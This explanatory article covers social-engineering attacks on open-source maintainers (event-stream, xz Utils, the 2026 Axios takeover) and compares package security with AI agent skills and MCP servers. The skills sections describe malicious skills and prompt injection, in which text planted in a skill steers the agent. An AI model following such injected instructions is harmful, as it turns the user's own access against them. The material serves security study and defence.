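# Social engineering of software maintainers and the security of AI agent extensions

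## How trust passes from a maintainer to the software a user installs

A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a software project or publish its releases. Social engineering of maintainers means deceiving or pressuring them into granting access or approving something harmful. It is one way to mount a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust, even though they have usually never heard of its maintainer.

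Such attacks are possible because programmers assemble most software from code that other people wrote. They download it as packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package that a piece of software needs and installs automatically is called a dependency. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, and *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) puts the total for a modern application in the hundreds or thousands. OpenSSF expects the public registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026 (*Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*).

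People have recently begun to install extensions in AI agents too. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, files or web services, and an extension is anything a user installs to give the agent new abilities. Extensions spread through public sites much as packages do, and attackers also use those sites.

### From a proposed change to an installed package

A stranger who finds a small bug in a JavaScript package can fix it in a copy of the source code and send the fix to the project as a "pull request", usually on the code-hosting site GitHub. In principle nobody has to trust the stranger yet, because a pull request doesn't change the package until somebody accepts it.

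A maintainer then reads the change and merges it. Everyone who uses the package now relies on that person's judgement, and on their having had enough time to review the change. Projects choose the people who hold this power in very different ways, and Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* describes both ends of the range. A popular 2013 blog post by the developer Felix Geisendörfer advised maintainers to give commit access, the right to change the code directly, to anyone who sent a pull request. Debian, one of the oldest open-source projects still running, makes candidates read a manual, find a mentor and meet a maintainer in person who can vouch for their identity.

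The build then turns source code into the file that users download. Some maintainers run the build on their own computers, and others use an automated build service. Either way, users now depend on the machine that runs it and on whoever can reach the credentials stored there.

To release the file, someone uploads it to the registry with a publishing credential, which can be a password, token or login session that allows its holder to publish a new version. The registry checks the credential but cannot verify that the person using it is supposed to have it. In 2018, npm also did not require the uploaded file to match the public source code, as CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* points out, so someone who read the source carefully could still miss what users were installing.

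Nobody has to approve a new release before it is installed. A project's list of dependencies often gives a range of acceptable versions, and the installer fetches the newest release in that range. Some packages also run a script when they are installed. An attacker who can publish a release therefore only has to wait for users to install it.

Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) traces 18 compromises back to the attacker's first unauthorised access. Five began with phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up their credentials, though one of those attempts may have failed. Another five exploited build services that ran privileged jobs in response to a stranger's pull request or comment, an exception to the rule that an unmerged proposal is harmless. In two cases, possibly three, somebody gave the attacker control.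 One was the compression tool xz Utils, whose maintainer yielded to a long pressure campaign. Stolen tokens explain most of the rest, but Valsorda had to guess at several of the causes because the victims published so little about how the attacker got in. Even with that uncertainty, fooling a person was at least as common a way in as any single technical mistake.

### Why so much rests on one person

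The best current measurement of how thinly maintainers are spread comes from Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*. They took a snapshot of 718,750 PyPI packages in February 2026 and gave each a maintenance score *m* from 0 to 10, based on its recent activity. Then they calculated what would happen to the whole collection if a package's score rose to 10 or fell to 0. The impact of package *p* is

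E(p) = Δm(p) × N(p)

where Δm(p) is the change in its score and N(p) is the number of packages that rely on it, directly or through other packages, counting itself. Raising a package from 4 to 10 when 50,000 packages rely on it has an impact of 6 × 50,000, or 300,000. For a package that nothing else uses, the impact can never exceed 10.

By this measure, 730 packages, or 0.1 per cent of the total, account for about 80 per cent of the impact. Of these, 311 (42.6 per cent) have a single maintainer.

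The 80 per cent is a share of a modelled quantity and does not measure damage from attacks. The count of maintainers can also be too low or too high. Tsakpinis and colleagues count one maintainer for a repository under an individual's account, even if that person has helpers, and for a repository under an organisation's account they count all the organisation's members, whether or not they work on the package. Still, npm looks similar. In August 2025, Open Source Security (2025) found that about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads that month had one maintainer. The pattern changed only among the most downloaded packages, where nine of the ten with over a billion downloads had more than one.

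A package doesn't attract more help as it becomes more important, because there is no rising price to draw in new suppliers as there would be in an ordinary market. Nesbitt's *Open source vs the invisible hand* (2026) observes that a library can go from a thousand downloads a week to ten million while its price stays at zero and its maintainer count at one. The number of bug reports does grow. In a 2024 survey reported in Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60 per cent of maintainers described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, made up of 44 per cent who would have liked to be paid and 16 per cent who would not. Sending them money can also be difficult, since only a third of the 730 high-impact PyPI packages link to a donation page.

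A tired maintainer therefore has good reason to welcome a volunteer, and the volunteer is usually genuine. Nesbitt's *How open source projects change hands* (2026) cites a study by Avelino and colleagues of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 16 per cent of which had lost all their core developers. Of those abandoned projects, 41 per cent survived, and a single new developer, most often a user of the project, rescued 86 per cent of the survivors. Many of these projects would not have survived if they had refused every stranger. But a handover typically consists of an email and a few changed permissions, neither of which helps the maintainer tell a rescuer from an attacker.

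### The event-stream handover, 2018

Event-stream was a JavaScript package for handling data as it arrives piece by piece. Its author, Dominic Tarr, first released it in 2011 and owned 422 packages on npm. By 2018 Tarr had stopped using it, but it still averaged about two million downloads a week. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) counted 3,931 other packages that depended on it.

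On 5 August 2018, someone using the name Antonio Macias published flatmap-stream, a small, harmless package. It supplied a feature that a user had requested for event-stream three years earlier and that Tarr had said would be welcome. Within the next month, a GitHub user, right9ctrl, emailed Tarr offering to take over maintenance of event-stream. Tarr agreed and gave right9ctrl full publishing rights on npm.

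Tarr's *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) makes the decision to share publishing rights sound quite ordinary. Sharing them had been common practice since npm's early days, Tarr had done it before, and this looked like "someone who was actually trying to help me". Tarr compared the reward for maintaining a popular package to a promotion from dishwasher to cook, with vastly more responsibility and no pay rise.

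The newcomer, right9ctrl, began with small, useful changes to event-stream, upgrading its dependencies and adding some examples, and released version 3.3.5 on 5 September. On 9 September right9ctrl added flatmap-stream as a dependency and released version 3.3.6. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0, but projects that stayed on version 3 continued to receive 3.3.6. All of this was harmless until 5 October, when a new version of flatmap-stream introduced the harmful code. The code then spread through version ranges. As Arvanitis and colleagues explain, many projects accepted any compatible event-stream from 3.3.5 upwards, and event-stream 3.3.6 in turn accepted any compatible flatmap-stream.

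The malicious code targeted customers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, so almost none of the people who downloaded the package were intended victims. The code took effect only when Copay's developers built a release of their app, which then included it. In the app, it looked for customers holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their account details and private keys to the attacker. Copay first believed that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 had shipped with the code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

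The attack was discovered almost by accident. On 29 October a developer, Jayden Seric, reported an odd warning in nodemon, a popular tool that depended on event-stream. The warning appeared because the harmful code used an outdated encryption function. On 20 November another user, Ayrton Sparling, traced the warning to flatmap-stream and raised the alarm. npm's security team heard on 26 November, removed the harmful versions of both packages and took ownership of event-stream. Tarr could not have withdrawn the release because he no longer had publishing rights. The harmful code had been available for 52 days, and Snyk put the number of downloads at 8 million. Snyk thought the attack might have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning.

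The attacker was the reviewer and held a valid publishing credential, so no break-in was needed. A signature on the release would only have confirmed that an authorised account had published it. The only decision that might have gone differently was Tarr's, made in a private email exchange about a package Tarr no longer used.

Registries have since become more careful about the transfers they handle themselves. npm used to mediate when somebody wanted an unused name, but it suspended the process in February 2021 after wrongly transferring a package, and it no longer transfers a name just because another person wants it. This doesn't prevent a maintainer from giving a package away privately, and some collections still let newcomers adopt abandoned packages without any maintainer's involvement. *How open source projects change hands* recounts that in June 2026 an attacker adopted more than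 400 such packages in the AUR, the user-run package collection of Arch Linux, and added a program that stole credentials. A user again noticed the attack, after finding a line that didn't belong in the build file of a virtual-reality streaming tool.

### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

An MCP server is a kind of agent extension that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from November 2024. The server describes each tool and its inputs, and the model decides when to call it. Some servers run remotely, and others run on the user's machine with the user's access to files. A package registry gives every release a version number, but the registry for MCP servers keeps no versions of the tool definitions, according to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), so a tool can change while the entry that lists it stays the same.

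"Plugin" is the most loosely defined of the terms. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 ran entirely on their providers' servers, could perform only the operations they had declared, and had to go through review. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. In today's coding agents, a plugin is more often a bundle the user installs locally, which may contain skills or MCP servers.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted it, that community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills, and that the major marketplaces don't require a security review.

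The folder's main file opens with a name and a short description, and the rest is instructions in ordinary language. When the agent starts, it loads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. When a request comes in, the model compares it with those descriptions and, if one seems relevant, reads that skill's full instructions. These may require it to read other files or run a script from the folder.

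The user gives broad approval at installation, before any of this happens. In December 2025, researchers at the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated the problem with a skill that was presented as a GIF maker and that downloaded and ran ransomware. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what people believe they are approving and what a skill can then do.

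### What differs between a package and a skill

Skills and npm packages both run with the user's permissions, so a malicious one can reach whatever the user can reach, including files and saved tokens. Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading attack on npm in 2025, used stolen publishing tokens to release more infected packages. Liu and colleagues rate code execution as "full" and vetting as "minimal" for npm packages, MCP servers and skills alike.

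So the difference in credentials is one of degree, though it can be large. An agent that handles someone's email or cloud account is already connected to it, so a skill's instructions can use that access without first stealing a password. The difference also depends on the runtime, the program that hosts the agent. Li and colleagues note that the same skill runs in a sealed-off environment on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, unless the user turns on its optional isolation. The skill format lets authors list the tools a skill may use, but some runtimes don't enforce the list.

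The timing of a skill's effects is only partly new. A package's code runs on installation, if it has an install script, or when a program reaches a call that a programmer wrote. A skill takes effect when the model selects it as relevant, which may be weeks later and in the middle of unrelated work. Packages can also have delayed effects. The code in flatmap-stream did nothing until Copay built a release. Approval can cover unseen changes in both cases, since a version range admits future releases and approval of a skill carries over to later edits of its text. But the model, rather than a programmer, determines when a skill is used. It selects the skill based on a description that the skill's author supplied, and a malicious author can word that description to match the most valuable requests.

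The difference in kind between packages and skills is in what determines their effects. A package does what its code specifies, and even code that is hard to read can be examined. Investigators eventually worked out exactly what flatmap-stream was for. A skill's instructions are prose, and their effect depends on how a particular model interprets them alongside a particular request, so a skill can be harmful without containing any harmful code.

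Li and colleagues compare skills with databases, where programmers can send a command and its data through separate channels so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command. In a skill, the author's directions and any text brought in from elsewhere reach the model without that separation.

This applies only to the prose, though. A script inside a skill is ordinary code, so all the lessons from decades of bad packages apply to it. Scripts may even account for more of the trouble. Liu and colleagues analysed 31,132 skills and found that the odds of a vulnerability were about twice as high in skills with scripts as in skills with instructions alone. Their definition of a vulnerability includes carelessness as well as malice, and they collected the skills in December 2025, when the format was two months old.

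### Maintainer, user or agent

An attacker who deceives one maintainer can reach everyone who already depends on the project. The same holds for a popular skill, because whoever takes control of it inherits its existing users. Such an attack takes patience. With event-stream, it took up to a month to get from the first harmless package to publishing rights, and about another month to introduce the harmful code.

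An attacker can deceive users without taking over an existing project. The attacker publishes a new package or skill and makes it look like a sensible choice, for example by giving it a name close to a well-known one or inflating its download counts and ratings. No maintainer has made a mistake in such a case. But the attacker starts with no audience and has to get each victim to choose the package or skill.

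Attackers can deceive an agent through prompt injection, which has no counterpart in ordinary packages. They place text in a skill's description, its instructions or something else the agent will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The user may have chosen the skill in good faith and may never see the malicious text. Li and colleagues point out that models respond differently to identical attacks, so it is hard to state in general how often prompt injection works. The skill format does not mark a skill's instructions as untrusted. When the agent runs one of the skill's scripts, the model normally receives only the output, not the source code, so it has less information than a maintainer reading a stranger's pull request.

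## xz Utils: a false contributor becomes a maintainer, 2021 to 2024

The event-stream attacker got publishing rights within a month. Whoever used the name Jia Tan worked for more than a year to get similar powers over xz Utils and then waited another year before misusing them.

xz Utils is a set of tools and a code library for compressing files, and almost every Linux system includes it. Lasse Collin designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and then looked after the software for more than a decade as an unpaid hobby. It was a small project. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, put the number of active people in its chat channel at around ten.

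xz was worth attacking because of a connection to OpenSSH that Collin had not created. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote servers, and it does not itself use xz. But several Linux distributions (complete operating systems assembled from thousands of packages), including Debian and Fedora, modify OpenSSH so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The systemd library depended on the xz library, so on those systems code hidden in xz could run inside OpenSSH, which controls who may log in.

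### Useful work, October 2021 to April 2022

Jia Tan's GitHub account dates from January 2021. Jia Tan's first contribution to xz, on 29 October that year, was a small settings file for text editors. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the social side of the case from public emails and commits, lists a second harmless patch a month later and several more after that. Jia Tan had also begun reviewing other people's code by mid-November, and Przymus and Durieux judge the reviews reasonable even when the code was complicated. Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address on 7 February 2022.

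The newcomer's contribution history looked normal. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* counts more than 500 patches by the account across several GitHub projects, starting in early 2022.

### The complaints, April to June 2022

In April 2022 Jia Tan sent another patch to the project's mailing list. Later that month, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not merged it and that patches sat on the list for years. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches.

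On 19 May a second person, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow. He wrote that his resources were too limited, that something had to change in the long term, and that Jia Tan had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future.

Kumar's messages became harsher. On 7 June he wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that his ability to care had been "fairly limited mostly due to longterm mental health issues". He also reminded the list that the project was an unpaid hobby. On 14 June Kumar accused Collin of choking the repository and asked why he was waiting to change maintainer.

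A week later Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's mental health, but said it was important to know one's limits, that "the community desires more", and that Collin could pass on either the C version or the Java version to someone else. On 22 June Kumar asked Jia Tan directly why Jia Tan couldn't simply commit the patch. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

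Much of what Kumar and Ens complained about was true. Patches did wait, releases were slow, and Collin had admitted that he was overstretched, so he had little basis for disputing their complaints. They made the existing arrangement unpleasant without needing to vouch for Jia Tan's character or skill, and Jia Tan, a polite volunteer who had been doing good work for months, was the obvious solution. It also helped that their grievances seemed separate, one about a patch and the other about the Java version, because two users with different complaints can look more like an impatient community than one user can.

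The pressure probably hastened a decision that Collin was already inclined to make, though it is hard to say how much it achieved. Cox concludes that it worked, but Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, in reply to a fairly civil question and before the harshest emails. He also wrote on the list that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer or handing the projects over, but that it was hard to find someone with the skills, the time and a lasting interest. Jia Tan appeared to have all three. Without Jia Tan's useful work, the people complaining would have had no candidate to push Collin towards.

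### Who were Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens?

The mailing list archive shows when two accounts complained and how Collin answered, but not who controlled the accounts. Most people who have studied the case believe they were sockpuppets, false identities that someone uses to pose as independent participants. The evidence is circumstantial, though there is a fair amount of it.

The journalist Brian Krebs, whom Cox cites, observed that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, which is unusual for an address somebody really uses. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the encryption keys of the accounts using the email provider Proton Mail dated from the day of the user's first post or a few days before. Proton users can generate new keys, so the accounts may be older. Securelist adds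 that the names suggested three different parts of the world, but the writers made similar mistakes in spelling and grammar.

Przymus and Durieux examined 307 mailing list messages and 2,944 GitHub events and found a cluster of new people on the list in 2022, six of whom were never active at any other time. They found no direct link between the accounts. Securelist also allows that Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom somebody else manipulated in early 2024, and that the complaints two years earlier may have been a coincidence.

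Sockpuppets are by far the best explanation for the 2022 emails. Taken alone, the emails could reasonably be put down to coincidence, since popular projects have many rude users. Coincidence became much less plausible in March 2024, when another group of previously unknown people, with the same style of email address, urged Debian to adopt the backdoored release. It is still unknown whether one person or a team ran the accounts.

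### Commit access and the first releases, late 2022 to January 2024

Collin handed over control in small steps. Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub in October 2022. In November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached them both, and named Jia Tan as a maintainer in the project's documentation. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, the first definite sign of commit access.

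The first release under Jia Tan's name is usually dated to 18 March 2023, when version 5.4.2 came out. According to Collin's review of the period on the website of his project, Tukaani, Jia Tan signed the tag, the label that marks a version in the repository, but Collin created and signed the archive that people downloaded. Jia Tan made and signed the archives for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin has since checked them all and found nothing malicious. Jia Tan therefore put out several clean releases before the first harmful one, and anyone who became suspicious early and inspected them would have been reassured.

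During 2023 Jia Tan took over more and more of the project's routine work. Przymus and Durieux classified the lines Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than code. Such changes attract little scrutiny and keep the contributor's name appearing regularly in the project's history. Jia Tan also announced releases and answered users' questions, and soon did more of this than Collin.

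Some of the chores also gave Jia Tan control over parts of the project. Two days after the 5.4.2 release, Jia Tan changed the settings of oss-fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, so that its bug reports went to Jia Tan. A GitHub form for reporting problems also listed Jia Tan's address, and in January 2024 the project's web page moved to a service that Jia Tan controlled. Collin kept sole access to the main Tukaani website and to his own copy of the repositories, and the projects moved back there after the attack.

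Collin's notes on the commits read like ordinary correspondence between two programmers who share a project. He approves most of them with a plain "OK", but he also records reverting one he disliked, fixing a memory leak in another, and, because Jia Tan kept insisting, accepting some additions he considered useless.

In June 2023 a newcomer called Hans Jansen proposed a small speed improvement, which Collin reworked and accepted. The backdoor later relied on the feature this change introduced. Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether the proposal was part of the plan, but Jansen's only other known activity was promoting the backdoored release nine months later.

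### The backdoored releases, February and March 2024

Collin traces the first preparatory commit to January 2024. On 23 February Jia Tan added the files that held most of the harmful code, and the next day published version 5.6.0. Someone could have used the backdoor to run commands on an affected server without logging in, but only with the attacker's private key.

Debian added the release to its development version, called unstable, on 26 February. The next day, Jia Tan began emailing a Red Hat employee about getting it into Fedora 40.

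On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading the xz library, one of several changes to reduce its dependencies, and systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. The change would have closed the backdoor's route into OpenSSH on any distribution that adopted it. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, has speculated that the attacker saw this coming and rushed, since the idea had come up publicly in late January. Meanwhile, users of Red Hat's distributions started to see errors caused by the backdoor in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Jia Tan offered an innocent explanation and on 9 March published version 5.6.1, which fixed the errors but kept the backdoor.

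The errors now became a reason to upgrade. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to take 5.6.1. The next day two unknown accounts said they had run into the same problem and wanted the new version. A Debian contributor objected to bringing in such a large update this way and asked whether the package's regular maintainer was still active and well. One of the accounts replied that Debian should just fix the bug "instead of having a policy debate", and added that the named maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years. Kumar and Ens had used the same approach on Collin, another overstretched volunteer. Debian updated on 27 March, and on 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to follow.

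### Why review missed the code

Collin read much of Jia Tan's work closely and corrected it often, so careless reviewing explains little of what happened. One harmful change in readable code did get past him, a tiny error in a build file that switched off a protective feature of the xz program. Cox thinks Collin probably didn't see it. The backdoor itself was placed where reading would not have revealed it.

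Most of the backdoor was in binary test files. A compression library needs samples of compressed data, including deliberately damaged ones, to check that it handles them properly. Nobody can read such a file the way they read source code. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation explained that people had made many of the samples by hand and that there was no better source for them than the files themselves. New samples of unexplained origin were therefore quite normal.

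The remaining part, which activated the rest, was never in the public repository. Jia Tan put it only in the release archive, the packed file that distributions download and build from. Like many older projects, xz adds generated files to its archives so that people can build the software without installing extra tools. People therefore expected the archive to differ from the repository, and the altered file was one of several that appeared only in the archive. At the time of the event-stream incident, npm packages could also differ from their public repositories.

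Someone who read the entire repository could have caught the error that switched off the protective feature. They would have seen little of the backdoor itself beyond some odd test data, which Collin describes as harmless without the part missing from the repository. Only eight of Jia Tan's commits turned out to be malicious.

A few months earlier, before version 5.4.5 became official, Collin had noticed that the archive Jia Tan made recorded the wrong file owners and permissions, most likely because Jia Tan had run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan wouldn't admit to this, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found no other fault and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 might have exposed the altered file, if Collin had then looked into a difference in a file that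 people rarely read.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the performance of a Debian unstable test machine and found that logins were using a surprising amount of processing power. Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new xz library and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund had also seen the Valgrind errors in the preceding weeks, and connected them to the slow logins.

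Freund at first suspected tampering with Debian's copy of the package and wrote to Debian's security team, but then traced the problem to the original release. Because the xz project itself seemed to be involved, Freund did not report the problem to it and instead alerted a private list for Linux distributions on 28 March 2024. The public announcement followed the next day.

Debian had already returned to an older version, and it soon halted package builds to rebuild the machines that ran them. Red Hat confirmed that the backdoored release had gone out in Fedora Rawhide (the development version) and the Fedora 40 beta. Linux Compatible also lists notices from Debian testing, Arch, Kali and Gentoo. Not everyone who received the release was exposed. Arch and Gentoo, for example, don't modify OpenSSH in the way the attack required. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the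 backdoor. They believe it was timed to suit the upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases.

Chance played a part in the discovery. The backdoor happened to slow down Freund's machine while he was measuring small delays, and he was stubborn enough to pursue one. In DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024), a discussion among five specialists, Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council was uneasy about how often security depends on a single alert analyst. He allowed that this impression might reflect selection bias, since such stories get reported. Other contributors were more positive, including Tobie Langel, a board member of the OpenJS Foundation, who argued that Freund could never have carried out the investigation on proprietary software.

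Both points seem right, and there is another reason not to credit luck alone. The backdoor had been causing visible errors for weeks, each of which needed a cover story, and the systemd change was about to close off its route in newer systems. Somebody might well have found it later, but no routine check was on course to do so, and millions of servers could have installed it by then.

### Similar approaches elsewhere

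On 15 April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which both support open-source projects, warned that the xz attack might not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of emails to a council that oversees OpenJS's JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names but had overlapping GitHub-associated addresses. They urged OpenJS to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, without naming any. The sender or senders also wanted to become maintainers of the project, despite having done little for it. OpenJS gave none of them access. Its team saw a similar pattern in two other projects, which OpenJS did not host, and alerted OpenJS leaders and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

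The alert doesn't name the projects or the senders, and nothing in it links them to Jia Tan. Scott guessed that xz had taught people to notice such approaches, rather than inspiring new ones. These attempts were much cruder. Jia Tan had done months of real work before anyone asked for a promotion, and had approached one tired maintainer. The people who emailed OpenJS asked for control from the start, and they wrote to a council whose members could discuss the emails with each other.

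Ginn and Arasaratnam's list of warning signs includes persistent requests from little-known people, endorsements from other unknowns, files that nobody can read and a false sense of urgency. They also advise maintainers to pay attention to their feelings, because messages that create self-doubt or a sense of not doing enough may be part of an attack. This is good advice, and the description fits the emails to Collin well, but it also fits a lot of the mail that maintainers get from real users.

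### Second reviewers, money and identity checks

Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend that, where possible, a second developer review every change before it is merged, including changes by maintainers. They concede that their technical recommendations won't stop a persistent social engineer. Aeva Black, then head of open-source security at CISA, said in the DFRLab discussion that this kind of review takes a lot of time and tooling and works less well for projects with one or a few maintainers.

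For xz, the second reviewer of Jia Tan's changes would have been Collin. A strict review rule would have required him to approve the test files, which he could not have read any better than anyone else, and it would not have covered the archive. A second person who built each archive independently and compared the results would have been more useful. After the disclosure, Arch switched to building xz from the repository, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change. Christopher Robinson of Intel and OpenSSF described experiments with automatic checks for tampering between source code and finished package. Provenance records, which are signed statements of the source and build process that produced a package, also address this kind of tampering.

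Nearly everyone who commented on the case wanted more money for maintainers. Langel called for professional maintenance of critical projects, and Ginn and Arasaratnam proposed Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for work on open-source infrastructure, as a model for other governments. The argument is that a maintainer with enough time can vet a new colleague and has less need of one. Scott argued that as long as maintainers are overburdened, attackers can gain leverage by offering help in bad faith.

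Even Fiona Krakenbürger, a co-founder of the Sovereign Tech Fund, said that money was not a complete solution. It would not have cured Collin's health problems, and a well-paid maintainer can still want to hand over a project after fifteen years. Accepting money also takes some arranging. According to his Tukaani statement, Collin set up a donation account only in January 2025, and he declines donations from people in Finland because of a Finnish law on collecting money. xz did benefit from another person's help after the attack, when a long-standing contributor who also works on Gentoo became its second maintainer.

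Identity checks provoked the most resistance. The alert recommends a mild form that Debian already practises, in which maintainers get to know one another, for instance at meetings or events. Companies run background and credit checks on staff. Robinson told DFRLab that volunteers would find such controls neither affordable nor socially acceptable, and Langel warned of both security theatre and an excessive crackdown.

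It is also unclear what an identity check would prove. In *Verify the identity of developers*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, farnz (2024) objected that a developer's nationality is a poor guide because the United States and other Western democracies have secretly attacked their own allies. A verified name is little evidence of a person's intentions, and an intelligence service could presumably send a real employee with real papers. Still, a face-to-face meeting would have made things harder for Jia Tan, who may have been several people. Perhaps the best argument for this modest obstacle is that a small group of volunteers would only have to do some travelling, while an attacker would lose a good deal of anonymity.

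### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. In *Half a Second*, a book-length account of the case last updated in July 2026, Mastronardi (2026) argues that nobody may ever do so.

Many observers suspected a government from the start. Fortune (2024) called the attack probably state-sponsored within weeks of its discovery. The patience and skill involved fit that view, as does the choice to seek secret access to widely used servers rather than quick profit. But this evidence doesn't point to any particular state. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept in 2024 that a criminal group or a lone developer was also possible.

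The technical clues have not established much about who Jia Tan was. Analysts studied the time zones recorded in Jia Tan's commits, but a participant on the Openwall (2024) security mailing list pointed out that anyone can fake a time zone. Collin has since given ordinary explanations for some of the entries that looked most suspicious. He says Jia Tan recorded one commit under Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had written much of it. An internet address in Singapore belonged to a commercial service that hides its customers' locations. Collin, who dealt with Jia Tan for longer than anyone else, has promised an article about how the backdoor got into the releases, but has given no date for it.

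## Axios: a fake company takes over a maintainer's computer, March 2026

In March 2026, attackers tricked Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, into installing a program that gave them control of his computer, and then published their own releases from his account. They took about two weeks and never asked for a role in the project. Jia Tan, by contrast, spent more than two years on xz Utils and depended on Lasse Collin to hand over authority step by step.

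Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to exchange data with web servers. In *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reports that Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 npm packages depend on it. A RAT, or remote access trojan, is a program that lets an outsider operate the computer it runs on.

### A founder, a Slack workspace and a video call

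Saayman described the deception in a post-mortem on 2 April, two days after the attack. Solar Designer (2026) quotes much of the post-mortem in *Re*, a message to the Openwall security mailing list. The attackers had contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company. They had copied the company's branding and the founder's likeness.

They invited him to a workspace on Slack, a chat service that many companies use. The workspace had a plausible name and the company's branding, and people in its channels shared LinkedIn posts that Saayman presumes led to the real company's account. It also had profiles for the company's staff and several other open-source maintainers, which he now presumes were fake.

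Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams meeting with what seemed to be a group of people. He saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He thought it was part of Teams and installed the missing item, which was the trojan. He later wrote that the whole operation was "extremely well co-ordinated" and had seemed genuine and professional.

Like the accounts that had pressed Collin, the invented colleagues could make a few people look like many, but they had much less to achieve. Saayman only had to believe that a company had staff and that meeting software needed an update, and most people who work online believe both every week. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) admits that he clicks "yes" to everything when a meeting is about to start and some program is missing.

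Other maintainers soon reported similar approaches, and The Hacker News describes several of them. Pelle Wessman, a maintainer of the testing tool Mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast and landed on an imitation of a real recording site. The site showed a believable error and offered an app to fix it. When Wessman refused the app, the attackers asked him to type a command instead. He refused again, and they erased the conversation. Attackers also led Jean Burellier, a Node.js contributor, to a fake Teams call through a LinkedIn message and two Slack workspaces. He declined the update and suggested another time for the call, and the attackers removed him from the workspaces.

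Matteo Collina, who maintains the web framework Fastify, escaped the scam partly because he was busy. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), he recalls a Slack invitation, a convincing pitch and a request to download "review software". He thinks he might have clicked if he had had more time that day. Willison, by contrast, blames haste for the scam's success. They could both be right, because being busy keeps some people out of the meeting but makes others careless when they join late.

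Most of the maintainers who came forward had refused, but this is weak evidence of how often the trick works, because anyone who fell for it without noticing would not have known to report it. The attackers needed to fool only one person with a package as popular as Axios.

### Three hours on npm

The times below come from Saayman's post-mortem and from Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers.

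| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attackers publish a harmless version of a new package, plain-crypto-js |
| 30 March, 23:59 | They publish a second version, with malicious code |
| 31 March, 00:05 | An automated scanner at the security firm Socket flags the second version as malware |
| 00:21 | The attackers release Axios 1.14.1, which installs plain-crypto-js |
| 00:23 | Huntress records its first infection, 89 seconds after the release |
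| 01:00 | The attackers release Axios 0.30.4, with the same dependency |
| About 01:00 | Users report the compromise on GitHub, and the attackers delete the reports |
| 01:38 | An Axios collaborator, DigitalBrainJS, publicly proposes a fix and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both Axios versions |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

Version 1.14.1 was therefore available for just under three hours, and 0.30.4 for about two and a quarter hours. Other investigators say the removal happened five to fifteen minutes later.

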